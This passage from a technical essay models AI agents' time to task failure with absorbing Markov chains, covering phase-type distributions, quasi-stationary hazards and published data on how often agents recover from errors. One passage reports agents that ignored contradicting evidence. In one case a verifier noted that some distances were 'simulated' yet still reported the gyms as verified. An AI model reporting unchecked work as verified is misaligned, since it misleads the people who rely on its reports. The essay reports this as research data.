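Nielsen and colleagues describe uniformization, which links the two forms. If the discrete chain takes one step at each tick of a clock that ticks at random, once per unit of time on average, the result is the continuous chain. This is also a good way to compute exp(Tt), as a sum of powers of Q weighted by the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, … ticks. No term in the sum is negative, so rounding errors stay small.

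The two chains have the same mean time to failure, 220, because (−T)⁻¹ = (I − Q)⁻¹ = N. The random ticks raise the standard deviation only from 216.4 to 216.9. About 64% of runs survive to time 100 in both chains.

The discrete and continuous chains differ slightly at the start. A clean run can't fail on its first step in the discrete chain, but in the continuous chain 0.07% of runs have failed by time 1. No continuous chain can avoid this, because it can pass through any sequence of phases in an arbitrarily short time. Converting a continuous chain to a discrete one is always exact, since a discrete chain with Q = exp(T) agrees with the continuous one at every whole unit of time.

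### Survival as a sum of exponentials

An eigenvalue μ of Q belongs to a particular mix of phases that one step merely rescales by μ. (The mix may have negative entries, so it need not be a probability distribution.) If the eigenvalues all differ, we can split the initial distribution into such mixes and let each shrink at its own pace. The survival function is then

S(n) = c₁μ₁ⁿ + c₂μ₂ⁿ + …  or, in continuous time,  S(t) = c₁exp(−λ₁t) + c₂exp(−λ₂t) + …

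where −λ₁, −λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of T. The coefficients sum to 1, but some can be negative. Surya (2018), in *Distributional Properties of the Mixture of Continuous-Time Absorbing Markov Chains*, gives a formula for them that needs only the matrix and its eigenvalues. For two phases it is

c₁ = α(Q − μ₂I)**1** / (μ₁ − μ₂)

and c₂ = 1 − c₁.

For the clean/contaminated chain with recovery, the eigenvalues solve μ² − 1.67μ + 0.6715 = 0, and so

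S(n) = 1.014 × 0.9954ⁿ − 0.014 × 0.6746ⁿ

The second term is less than 0.1 percentage points after seven steps. From then on the curve is practically a single exponential, and the hazard is about 0.46% per step. The larger eigenvalue, 0.9954, is the decay parameter.

A stricter grader changes the coefficients but not the eigenvalues. The probability that a run ends clean is 0.921 × 0.9954ⁿ + 0.079 × 0.6746ⁿ, so on long tasks it falls at the same rate as the survival probability.

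Two complications can arise. One is a repeated eigenvalue, which can bring in powers of time. Suppose a run fails at its second error, and errors arrive with the same probability q at every step. A run survives n steps if it has had no errors or exactly one, so

S(n) = (1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

The factor n counts the steps at which the single error could have occurred. In general, k phases in series with the same rate λ give terms up to tᵏ⁻¹exp(−λt). Phases in parallel with the same rate give no powers of t, because a run that passes through only one of them has a constant hazard.

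The other complication is a pair of complex eigenvalues, which adds a fading wave to the survival curve. Complex eigenvalues require at least three phases and a loop. Survival still never increases, but the hazard can rise and fall. Suppose an agent plans, acts and checks in strict rotation, and 10% of its checks end in failure. In discrete time, with one step per phase, the hazard is 0, 0, 10%, 0, 0, 10% and so on. If each phase instead lasts an exponentially distributed time with mean 1, different runs soon reach the check at different times, and the wave fades. Over the mean duration of one loop, it shrinks about 77-fold relative to survival.

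A more persistent wave needs many more phases. Fackrell (2003), in *Characterization of Matrix-exponential Distributions*, reports a lower bound proved by Colm O'Cinneide. If the slowest-fading term decays at rate λ₁ and a wave of angular frequency θ decays at rate λ₂, the chain needs at least πθ/(λ₂ − λ₁) phases. For a wave that loses half its relative height per cycle, the minimum is 29 phases. A regular rise and fall in a continuous chain's hazard would therefore be evidence of many phases.

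### Series, parallel and early exits

Most applied models use one of a few standard arrangements, in which a run never returns to a phase it has left.

| Arrangement | Path of a run | Survival function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series with equal rates (Erlang) | start → phase 1 → phase 2 → … → phase k → failed | exp(−λt) × [1 + λt + … + (λt)ᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!] |
| Series with different rates (hypoexponential) | the same path | for two phases, [λ₂exp(−λ₁t) − λ₁exp(−λ₂t)] / (λ₂ − λ₁) |
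| Parallel (hyperexponential) | start → one of the phases, chosen at random → failed | α₁exp(−λ₁t) + … + αₖexp(−λₖt) |
| Series with early exits (Coxian) | start → phase 1 → phase 2 → … → phase k → failed, with a shortcut from every phase to failed | a sum of exponentials that depends on the exit rates |

The clean/contaminated chain without recovery is a series of two phases. A run must pass through both before it fails, so its hazard starts at zero and rises. A parallel arrangement describes differences between runs that are fixed from the start, such as whether the agent understood the task. The runs in the worse phases fail first, so the hazard among the surviving runs falls. A Coxian chain can produce a rising or a falling hazard, depending on whether the later phases are more dangerous than the earlier ones.

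Fackrell reports a theorem that any chain without loops has the same survival function as some Coxian chain, so a modeller who only wants to describe a curve and is willing to rule out loops needs no other arrangement. Fackrell also presents the Coxian chain in another form, where runs can start at any phase in the series but fail only from the last.

### How wide the family is

Phase-type distributions remain phase-type under several common operations, and in each case we can build the new chain directly.

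For a sum of two independent phase-type times, the second chain starts when the first is absorbed. For a mixture, one of the two chains is chosen at random at the start and used throughout. For a minimum, both chains run at once, with their phases recorded as a pair, until either is absorbed. If a run can fail through bad reasoning or, independently, through a crash in the surrounding software, its time to failure is the minimum of the two failure times. Its survival function is the product of their survival functions, and its hazard is the sum of their hazards. A sum or mixture needs as many phases as the two chains have together. A minimum may need as many as the product of their phase counts, which is twelve if there are three phases for reasoning and four for the software.

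*A Closure Characterization of Phase-Type Distributions* (Maier and O'Cinneide, 1992) proved that every continuous phase-type distribution can be built from exponential times and the time zero by adding them, mixing them, and repeating a stage a random number of times. The repetition has a fixed chance of stopping after each round and creates the loops in the Markov chain.

Phase-type distributions can also approximate any distribution of positive times as closely as we like. This is possible because an Erlang series of k phases with mean m has standard deviation m/√k, so with enough phases it takes almost exactly time m. We can divide the time axis into short intervals and give each interval a series with many phases and a mean in that interval. If runs enter each series with the probability that the target distribution gives to its interval, the chain's absorption time approximately follows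 the target distribution.

However, *A tractable class of multivariate phase-type distributions for loss modeling* (2021) notes that the result fails for any fixed number of phases. Neuts pointed out that some very simple distributions need a prohibitive number of phases, and Fackrell gives Neuts's example of a delayed exponential. An agent's time to failure would have this distribution if the agent could not fail in the first hour and had a constant hazard afterwards. An Erlang series with a mean delay of one hour needs 400 phases to reduce the standard deviation to three minutes.

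If the number of phases is unlimited, a chain can closely approximate any success curve that falls from 1 to 0, so the claim that time to failure has a phase-type distribution excludes almost no curves. The claim becomes testable when the modeller limits the number of phases or their arrangement.

### Which curves are exactly phase-type

An exact match is harder than an approximation. Bladt and Nielsen (2017), in *Phase-Type Distributions*, place the phase-type distributions inside a larger class, the matrix-exponential distributions. Apart from a possible chance of failing at time zero, these have densities that are finite sums of exponentials, possibly multiplied by powers of t or by waves. O'Cinneide (1990) proved which of them come from a finite continuous chain. Leaving aside the trivial case of certain failure at time zero, the distribution must meet two conditions:

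- The density is continuous and positive at every time after zero.
- The slowest-decaying exponential is free of waves, and every wave decays strictly faster.

The density proportional to exp(−t)(2 + cos t) meets the first condition but not the second, so no finite continuous-time chain produces it. Its oscillating term decays at the same rate as its non-oscillating term, not faster.

Both conditions hold for any chain. The density is positive because a run can follow some path to failure in any amount of time. For the other condition, choose a number θ at least as large as the fastest leaving rate and let K = I + T/θ, which has no negative entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, K has a non-negative real eigenvalue μ₁ that is at least as large as the absolute value of every other eigenvalue. The others therefore lie in the disc of radius μ₁ around zero, where only μ₁ itself has real part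 μ₁, so their real parts are smaller. Since T = θ(K − I), each eigenvalue μ of K corresponds to an eigenvalue θ(μ − 1) of T, so T also has a real eigenvalue that is larger than the real part of every other.

The converse, that every density meeting the conditions has a chain, was harder to prove. Horváth and Telek (2015), in *A constructive proof of the phase-type characterization theorem*, build such a chain. They use a long series of fast, equal phases and let runs start at different points along it. Each starting point contributes a narrow hump, and together the humps trace the density up to some chosen time. A second block of phases corrects the rest. If the density touched zero, some starting probabilities could be negative.

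A density with a short formula can require a huge chain. Horváth and Telek's worked example turned a density with six terms into a chain with 403,309 phases, though they say this is very far from the minimum. Fackrell reports O'Cinneide's result on the minimum size for a density proportional to ((t − a)² + ε)exp(−t), which dips almost to zero at t = a when ε is small. With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, a Coxian chain needs 103 phases.

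### The tail is always exponential in the end

The slowest-decaying term eventually outlasts all the others. Horváth and Telek show that the density of a continuous phase-type distribution ends up proportional to tᵏ⁻¹exp(−λ₁t), where k is the number of times the slowest rate λ₁ counts. The hazard therefore settles at λ₁, whatever it did before. (Discrete chains have more freedom. A chain can fail at exactly step 20, or cycle forever like the planning agent above.)

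This rules out exact matches to some common curves. The Weibull distribution has survival function exp(−(t/s)^κ), and for κ below 1 its hazard keeps falling towards zero. METR's logistic curve, read as a survival function, is the log-logistic distribution, and its hazard also falls towards zero. If a finite chain's hazard settles at a positive value, its survival function must eventually drop below either curve.

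But "eventually" may be a long way off. The table compares the log-logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour with a parallel chain with three phases. In this chain, 24% of runs have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, 45% have a rate of 0.6 and 31% have a rate of 2.5.

| Task length | Log-logistic | Three-phase chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 49% |
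| 2 hours | 33% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 11% |
| 16 hours | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 32 hours | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 64 hours | 1.5% | 0.04% |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart using data on tasks of up to eight hours, but at 64 hours their predictions differ by a factor of nearly 40. Adding phases would make them agree over a longer, but still finite, range of task lengths. Bladt therefore warns that phase-type approximations to heavy-tailed distributions "will always be bad in the tails". *Inhomogeneous phase–type distributions and heavy tails* (2018) studies one way to address this, which replaces the chain's constant rates with rates that all change over time by a common factor.

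### Different chains with the same curve

Different chains can have the same survival function, and the simplest example is a constant hazard. Hobolth and colleagues show that if every phase has the same exit rate λ to failure, the time to failure is exponential, however many phases there are and however runs move between them. This is because the failure rate is always λ times the fraction of runs surviving, so S′(t) = −λS(t). Even a perfect fit of Ord's curve would therefore not show that agents have a single working state.

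Fackrell gives an example with two phases, which he adapts from Botta, Harris and Marchal. The survival function is

S(t) = ⅔ exp(−2t) + ⅓ exp(−5t)

One chain that produces it is parallel: two thirds of runs fail at rate 2, one third fail at rate 5, and no run ever changes phase. Another is a series, in which 40% of runs start in a safe first phase, leave it at rate 2 and enter a second phase where they fail at rate 5. The other 60% start in the second phase. (Fackrell's thesis misprints these shares as 20% and 80%.)

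A falling hazard across runs doesn't show that any individual run gets safer as it goes on. In both chains, the hazard across all runs falls from 3 to 2, but each run's risk stays constant in the parallel chain and can only rise, from 0 to 5, in the series chain.

The clean/contaminated chain has the same ambiguity. For runs that start clean, the survival function depends on only two quantities, qb and q + r + b. Here are three chains for which these are 0.0015 and 0.33:

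| | Errs and recovers | Rarely errs, then fails fast | Errs at once, then lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error probability q | 0.03 | 0.00461 | 0.325 |
| Recovery probability r | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure probability b | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.00461 |
| Survives 100 steps | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Mean steps to failure | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Ends clean after 100 steps | 58% | 63% | 0% |
| Mean steps to failure if q halves | 420 | 437 | 223 |

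The three survival functions agree at every step, so we can't tell from success data whether an agent recovers from its mistakes, at least when the grader passes every run that hasn't failed for good. The difference matters for improving the agent, because halving the error probability nearly doubles the mean time to failure for the first two agents but barely increases it for the third. A grader that passes only clean runs would immediately distinguish the third agent from the others, but the first two agents' pass rates would differ by only five percentage points at 100 steps.

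The curve leaves even more of a larger chain undetermined. By Fackrell's count, a general chain with p phases has p² + p parameters, while its distribution has only 2p. A six-phase chain therefore has 42 parameters, but the curve can determine at most 12.

Fackrell says phases can be purely fictitious, a flexible device for describing a curve, or can stand for something physical. The distinction isn't always clear. In a study he cites of breakdowns and repairs of a power station's coal pulveriser, the phases of a fitted Coxian chain could be interpreted as stages in the life of the machine. Interpreting an agent's phases that way requires evidence from inside the runs, such as logs of when an error occurred and whether the agent corrected it.

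## When a chain with many states settles to a flat hazard

An agent that makes and repairs mistakes can still have a constant hazard. Each run keeps moving between states, but if the mix of states among the surviving runs stops changing, so does the hazard. Similarly, human death rates, which demographers long assumed to rise exponentially with age, rise more slowly at advanced ages and may level off in a "mortality plateau". *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) shows that a plateau appears whenever the mix of states among survivors approaches a limit.

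### Why the mix of surviving runs settles

If 1,000 runs of the clean/contaminated chain with recovery (q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05) all start clean, then on average 30 are contaminated after one step. On the next step, 7.5 of these recover and 1.5 fail, while 29 clean runs pick up an error, so the contaminated group grows to 50. As the group grows, it also loses more runs per step, and its share levels off at 9.2% of the surviving runs. From then on, the hazard is constant at 5% of 9.2%, or 0.46% per step, and the clean and contaminated groups both shrink at that rate.

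The general argument starts by conditioning on survival. Let a(n) be the row of shares of the surviving runs in each transient state after n steps. To get the next row, move the runs one step with Q and rescale so that the shares again sum to 1:

a(n) = αQⁿ / αQⁿ**1**  and  a(n+1) = a(n)Q / a(n)Q**1**

The denominator a(n)Q**1** is the fraction of current survivors that survive one more step, so the hazard on that step is 1 − a(n)Q**1**.

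Now look for a mix u that this update leaves unchanged. It must satisfy

uQ = μu, where μ = uQ**1**

so u is a left eigenvector of Q, scaled to sum to 1, and μ is its eigenvalue. Such a mix is a quasi-stationary distribution. Runs that have this mix keep it for as long as they survive, and their hazard is 1 − μ at every step.

By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, there is exactly one such mix if Q is irreducible, meaning a run can get from any transient state to any other. Its eigenvalue is the decay parameter μ₁, the largest eigenvalue of Q. The matching right eigenvector, a column v with Qv = μ₁v, also has only positive entries. If the chain doesn't move in a fixed cycle, every other eigenvalue is smaller than μ₁ in absolute value.

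It remains to show that runs approach this mix from any start. Scale v so that uv = 1. For large n, the term with the largest eigenvalue dominates Qⁿ, and

αQⁿ ≈ μ₁ⁿ (αv) u

Since αv is a number, it cancels along with μ₁ⁿ when we divide by the sum of the entries to get the shares, leaving only u. So a(n) tends to u and the hazard tends to 1 − μ₁.

J. N. Darroch and Eugene Seneta proved these results for finite discrete chains in 1965 and for continuous ones in 1967. *Quasi-stationary distributions for discrete-state models* (van Doorn and Pollett, 2013) surveys the large literature that followed. The meaning of "decay parameter" varies between authors, and some use it for the exponential rate of a continuous chain, as in *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025). For the chain with recovery, the eigenvalue μ₁ is 0.9954 and the corresponding rate, −ln μ₁, is 0.0046.

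### What the starting state changes

The starting state has no effect on the final hazard, but it affects how many runs survive to reach it. On long tasks the survival function is approximately (αv)μ₁ⁿ. For the chain with recovery, the entries of v are 1.014 for a clean start and 0.858 for a contaminated one. An agent that misreads the task at the start is therefore about 15% less likely to survive any long task than one that starts clean.

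The right eigenvector also matters when researchers estimate the mix from logs. If they count the contaminated steps in runs that have survived for a very long time, they will get 7.9% in the chain with recovery, not 9.2%. Runs that were contaminated halfway through were more likely to fail before being collected, so contaminated steps are rarer in the middle of the collected runs than at the end. *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains* (Colonius and Rasmussen, 2020) gives the general formula, also due to Darroch and Seneta, in which the long-run share of time in state i is uᵢvᵢ. Multiplying 7.9% by b would give a hazard of 0.0040, about 14% too low. Researchers can avoid this error by recording the state of every surviving run at the same moment.

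### How quickly the hazard settles

The distance between the current mix and its limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

(|μ₂| / μ₁)ⁿ

where μ₂ is the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value. For the chain with recovery the ratio is 0.6746/0.9954 = 0.678, so the distance halves about every 1.8 steps. With no recovery, the eigenvalues are 0.97 and 0.95, the ratio is 0.979, and halving the distance takes 33 steps.

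The table also includes the earlier chain in which some errors become entrenched and the agent can never repair them. All runs start clean.

| | All errors repairable (r = 0.25) | Some errors become entrenched | No recovery (r = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final hazard per step | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 0.03 |
| Final share of survivors that are contaminated | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| Steps for the distance to halve | 1.8 | 17 | 33 |
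| Steps until the hazard is within 1% of its limit | 12 | about 102 | about 178 |
| Runs still going by then | 96% | 40% | 1% |
| Largest gap from a constant-hazard curve with the same mean | 1.3 points | 7.5 points | 14 points |

With recovery, the hazard becomes almost flat before 5% of runs have failed. The agent's survival curve never differs by more than 1.3 percentage points from that of an agent with a single working state, so the two would be very hard to tell apart from successes and failures alone. This is one way Ord's constant hazard could hold for an agent that repairs its mistakes.

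Without recovery, the same theory predicts that the hazard eventually flattens, but nearly all the failures in a dataset would occur while it is still rising. At the chain's 50% horizon of 44 steps, the hazard is 0.024, a fifth below its limit. A flat hazard therefore describes the data well only if the hazard settles before most runs fail.

Méléard and Villemonais turn this into a comparison of two rates. In discrete time, the rate of settling is ln(μ₁/|μ₂|) and the rate of failure is −ln μ₁. If settling is much faster, runs reach the quasi-stationary mix early and then fail at a constant rate for a long time. For the chain with recovery, the rates are 0.39 and 0.0046, so settling is 84 times as fast as failure. Without recovery, they are 0.021 and 0.030, so failure is faster.

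The starting state matters as well as these rates. Méléard and Villemonais computed an example with a population of at most 100 animals, each giving birth at rate 1.1 and dying at rate 1. Settling is almost 1,800 times faster than extinction. A population that starts with 100 animals settles almost at once. But one that starts with a single animal will probably die out soon, and only about 9% of such populations survive by the time the mix comes within 0.05 of its limit. An agent whose runs usually begin close to failure could behave the same way.

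The ratio of the largest to the smallest entry of the right eigenvector is one indicator of this problem. *On quantitative convergence to quasi-stationarity* (2014) shows that, given this ratio, we can use the standard methods for chains that never end to bound how quickly the chain settles. The ratio is 1.18 for the chain with recovery, so the starting state makes little difference there.

### When survival is exactly exponential

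Two conditions make the hazard constant from the first step. One is a quasi-stationary start. If the initial distribution is u, the survivors after n steps have the same mix as the runs had at the start, so their chance of surviving m more steps is also the same:

S(n + m) = S(n)S(m)

Only an exponential success curve has a flat hazard at every task length. A benchmark might come close to this curve if it started agents on projects that similar agents had already been working on for a long time.

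The hazard is also flat when failure is equally likely from every transient state. For example, the surrounding software might be equally likely to crash at every step, whatever the agent is doing.

When every state has the same hazard, the overall hazard is flat even while the mix of states is still changing, so a flat hazard doesn't show that the mix has settled. In another of Méléard and Villemonais's examples, a process moves among 100 states until a catastrophe ends it. The catastrophe is equally likely in every state, so the hazard is exactly flat throughout. With a catastrophe rate of 0.5, only about three in ten million processes are still running when the mix comes within 0.05 of its limit.

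Survival is nearly exponential under weaker versions of either condition, when the states have only slightly different chances of failure or when failure is rare compared with movement between states. The chain with recovery is an example of rare failure. A clean run can't fail on its next step and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of doing so, but runs enter and leave contamination about six times on average before failing.

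### When the argument fails

The no-recovery chain is not irreducible, because a contaminated run can never become clean again. It has two quasi-stationary distributions. The first is 40% clean and 60% contaminated, with a hazard of 0.03, and the second is entirely contaminated, with a hazard of 0.05. Runs that start clean approach the first and runs that start contaminated stay in the second, so the final hazard depends on the starting state.

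In general, we can divide the transient states into groups within which runs can circulate, each with its own largest eigenvalue. The largest of these among the groups that runs can reach from their starting states determines where the hazard settles, because the surviving runs are increasingly those that spent a long time in the safest group. If no run can move between groups, the limit describes only the safest kind of run, and the hazard can fall for a long time as it approaches that limit. If runs can move between groups but rarely do, the hazard may look flat at one level for a while and then drift to another.

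Ties between groups slow settling even more. Recall the agent that fails at its second error, with the same error probability q before and after the first. Both working states have the eigenvalue 1 − q, so the ratio is 1 and the distance doesn't shrink by a constant factor per step. Instead, the hazard after n steps is

q × nq / (1 − q + nq)

which approaches q only about as fast as 1/n approaches zero. With q = 0.03, it takes about 3,200 steps to get within 1%, by which time fewer than one run in 10⁴⁰ survives. Colonius and Rasmussen analyse chains with several groups, including this kind of tie.

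A chain with infinitely many states, such as one that counts an agent's accumulated errors without limit, may have no quasi-stationary distribution or infinitely many. Champagnat and Villemonais (2022) give conditions under which a quasi-stationary distribution exists even if runs can't move freely between all the states. A finite chain always has at least one, but a chain that moves in a strict cycle, like the agent that plans, acts and checks in rotation, may never converge to one.

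Even when the chain settles quickly, the hazard stays flat only if the transition probabilities in Q stay the same throughout a run. Suppose the recovery probability falls slowly from 0.25 to 0.10 as the agent's context fills with old mistakes. The mix of states among surviving runs adjusts within a few steps, so the hazard rises gradually from about 0.0046 to about 0.0088 as recovery becomes less likely.

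Researchers can look for drift in logs. The TraceToChain software in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits a chain to transitions pooled from all stages of a run, then compares its predicted finishing times with the actual ones. A mismatch can show that exit probabilities change during the run, in which case the paper recommends splitting the traces into segments before counting transitions. The paper tests this only on controlled traces, where the fitted chain passed for all seven agent frameworks, and leaves raw traces from standard agent benchmarks for later work.

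### Do agents leave a contaminated state quickly?

In the clean/contaminated chain, how fast the hazard settles depends mainly on the sum q + r + b. Fast recovery and fast failure both make this sum large, so an agent that rarely errs but fails within a few steps of an error also has an almost flat hazard. The hazard settles slowly when errors persist for many steps without being repaired or causing failure. So we need evidence on how long errors stay in a run and what share of them agents repair.

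*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct data, from 1,259 runs on computer-use and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as recovered if the agent resolved it without outside help before the run ended, even if the agent never acknowledged the mistake. In one web task, an agent typed a departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that.

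Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on the computer-use tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. Recoveries were usually quick, with medians of two and three steps, but the longest took 78 steps on computer-use tasks and 48 on web tasks.

The chain with r = 0.25 matches the agents' typical recovery speed, with contaminated spells lasting a median of two steps. But 83% of its spells end in recovery (r/(r + b)), a much larger share than the agents managed. It also can't account for the slow recoveries. If a spell ended with probability 0.3 at every step, the chance of one lasting 78 steps or more would be about one in a trillion. A single recovery probability for all errors therefore describes these agents poorly.

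The chain with entrenched errors is closer. Agents in it repair 62.5% of errors, also with a median of two steps, and never repair the rest. It still has no slow recoveries, so a better model would let agents occasionally escape entrenchment. The hazard's settling time now depends on the slowest kind of error. Most repairs in this chain take only a few steps, yet the hazard takes about 100 steps to settle.

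Errors seem to persist for much of a failed run. Wang and colleagues found that the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run in 88 failed runs. In the chain with r = 0.25, by contrast, the fatal error enters on average only about three steps before failure in a run that lasts 220 steps. Even with no recovery, the chain's median gap is only about 38% of the run. Without recovery, the gap would reach 67% only if errors entered clean runs about twice as fast as contaminated runs failed.

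Part of the difference comes from how Wang and colleagues measured the gap. They placed the symptom at the step where the agent gave its faulty final output or the run ended, which may be long after the run had become unrecoverable. The median gap was 5.5 steps, although the mean was 17.9 and the longest was 126. The runs were also short. One system's annotated runs had a median length of only nine steps, so they would typically have ended before even the fast chain's hazard had settled.

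The annotations suggest why some errors become entrenched. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent explicitly acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and four of these responses removed part of the faulty state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way.

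However, this sample contains only failures, so it leaves out almost all the errors that agents repaired. A few appear among the 11 of 88 runs in which Wang and colleagues placed the fault later than the step that earlier human labellers had called decisive. In most of these 11 runs, the labelled step was a real error that the agents repaired, and a different fault made the run fail. The gap of 0.67 therefore describes fatal errors and can't be used to estimate how common they are among all errors. It is compatible with Duan and colleagues' finding that agents repair about half their errors, most of them quickly.

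Recovery also varies a lot between models. On the computer-use tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The difference was similar on tasks where both models made errors, but the median recovery took two steps for each model. If newer models repair more errors at the same speed, their final hazard will be lower, but it won't necessarily settle sooner.

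Smaller models recover much less. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used a language model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tool-use benchmarks. About 19% of Qwen3-8B's steps contained an error, and it later recovered from 18.7% of these errors. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any, and in only 3.4% on the harder benchmark, where the agent must also interact with a simulated user. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the recovery rates. Li and Cai's method, which trains the model on examples of recovery, raised the two rates by a further 2.5 and 2.7 percentage points.

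These percentages are the shares of errors that the agent ever repaired, not values of r. In a long run of the clean/contaminated chain, that share equals r/(r + b). With b = 0.05, a share of 18.7% would mean r is about 0.012, but if contaminated runs failed faster, r would have to be higher to give the same share. To estimate r, researchers need to know how many steps each error lasted, including errors that were still present when the run ended.

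Repairing some errors may not be enough to save a run. Among the 727 runs with at least one error and a recorded outcome, Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from all errors, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. We would expect this if one remaining error usually makes a run fail. But runs with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so their tasks are probably harder on average. And 40% of the runs in which the agent recovered from every error the annotators found still failed, so there must be other causes of failure or errors that the annotators missed.

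The recovery probability r may also change during a run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. Alternatively, some types of error may be easier to fix, so an agent that has fixed one can usually fix another of the same type. If agents do learn from their repairs, r rises during a run and the hazard keeps falling as long as the learning continues.

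## Structures that make the hazard fall and the tail heavier

An agent's hazard can fall during a run even if the agent learns nothing. The hazard is the average exit rate of the surviving runs. That average drops when runs move into safer phases, or when runs in dangerous phases fail and no longer count towards it.

The two effects add up exactly. In a continuous chain, let a be the row of shares of surviving runs in each phase and x the column of exit rates, so the hazard is h = ax. As runs move and fail, the shares change at the rate a′ = aT + ha, where the term ha keeps their sum at 1. Multiplying by x gives h′ = aTx + h². Now split T into a matrix G for moves between phases, minus the exit rates on the diagonal:

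h′ = aGx − (Σ aᵢxᵢ² − h²)

The first term is the average rate at which moves between phases change a run's own exit rate. The bracket is the variance of exit rates among the surviving runs. Because a variance is never negative, losing weaker runs can only lower the hazard, while moves between phases can raise or lower it.

The hazard can fall even when no run ever gets safer, as in Fackrell's series chain. Its hazard starts at 3. Runs entering the dangerous phase raise it at a rate of 4, but the loss of runs already there lowers it at a rate of 6, so it falls.

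### A start worse than the long-run mix

The clean/contaminated chain with recovery (q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05) settles at a quasi-stationary mix with 9.2% of surviving runs contaminated. Its hazard falls or rises on the way there depending on where the runs start:

| Step | Hazard, all start contaminated | Hazard, quasi-stationary start | Hazard, all start clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.00% | 0.46% | 0% |
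| 2 | 3.68% | 0.46% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 2.72% | 0.46% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 1.54% | 0.46% | 0.36% |
| 10 | 0.62% | 0.46% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.46% |

When every run starts contaminated, all runs have the same exit rate, so the variance is zero and the fall initially comes entirely from recovery. In this chain the contaminated share moves towards 9.2% without overshooting, so any starting share above 9.2% gives a falling hazard. If 20% of runs start contaminated, the hazard starts at 1% and falls by about half.

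With more states, the hazard can also rise and then fall. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) uses a chain of five working states in a row, with failure just beyond state 1. A run moves one state away from failure at rate 1.5 and one state towards it at rate 1. For runs that start in state 1, the hazard starts at 1 and falls. For runs that start in state 5, it starts at zero and rises. For runs that start in state 3, it rises past its final level as some runs drift down to state 1, then falls as the survivors spread out into the safer states. All three hazards approach 0.037, which is also the constant hazard of runs that start in the quasi-stationary distribution.

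The right eigenvector of this chain implies that a run starting in state 1 is about 43% as likely to survive a long task as one starting in state 5.

Aalen and Gjessing also point out that if two groups differ only in how close to failure they start, the ratio of their hazards declines towards 1. In the table above, the ratio between contaminated and clean starts is about 4 at step 5, 1.4 at step 10, and practically 1 by step 20. If the groups differ in how fast they drift towards failure, their hazards remain different. So if a better briefing lowers an agent's hazard only early in the run, it has probably improved the agent's starting state but not its error rate.

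Steinsaltz and Evans (2004), in *Markov mortality models*, show that one popular model of ageing can approximate any reasonable hazard data if the modeller chooses the initial distribution to match. They warn against treating a good fit as support for the model. Similarly, a modeller who matches an agent's success curve by adjusting the share of runs that start in each state learns little about the chain. Reading the first few steps of a sample of runs would give an independent estimate of those shares.

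It can be hard to tell whether the starting state is what makes the hazard fall. After a heart attack, for example, a patient's risk of death is very high at first and then falls sharply. Aalen and Gjessing suggest that patients begin next to the absorbing state and that survivors then move away from it. But Philip Hougaard had already fitted the same kind of data well by assuming that some patients were at much higher risk than others throughout.

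### Branches that runs never leave

Hougaard's explanation corresponds to a parallel arrangement of phases. Suppose an agent understands the task in some runs and misreads it in others, and never changes its mind. Each run has a constant hazard, which is higher if the agent misread the task. No run moves between phases, so G is zero and the equation for the hazard becomes

h′ = −(variance of exit rates among surviving runs)

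This proves that a mixture of constant hazards has a falling hazard for as long as the surviving runs have different hazards. The statistician Frank Proschan proved the theorem in 1963 while studying failures of aircraft air-conditioning systems. In a comment published with Aalen and Gjessing's article, Henry Block and Thomas Savits recount that he wanted to explain why the systems seemed to improve with age in the pooled data when each had a constant failure rate.

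Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains the falling rate by showing that the share of strong units among the survivors grows over time. With more than two branches, a branch's share grows while its exit rate is below the current average and shrinks once the average drops below that rate, so only the safest branch's share grows throughout.

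Take an equal mixture of runs with half-lives of 15 and 240 minutes:

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/15) + ½ × 2^(−t/240)

The table compares it with a single exponential that has the same 50% point, about 45 minutes.

| Task length | Success, mixture | Success, single exponential | Weak runs among survivors | Hazard of mixture per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 86% | 39% | 2.0% |
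| 45 minutes | 50% | 50% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 16% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 8 hours | 12.5% | 0.07% | practically 0% | 0.3% |

At eight hours, the mixture succeeds almost 200 times as often as the single exponential. It does worse on short tasks because half the runs are weak. Together, these differences lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.32 to 0.22. A ratio of 0.22 is within the range for METR's models, so hidden differences of about this size could explain their ratios.

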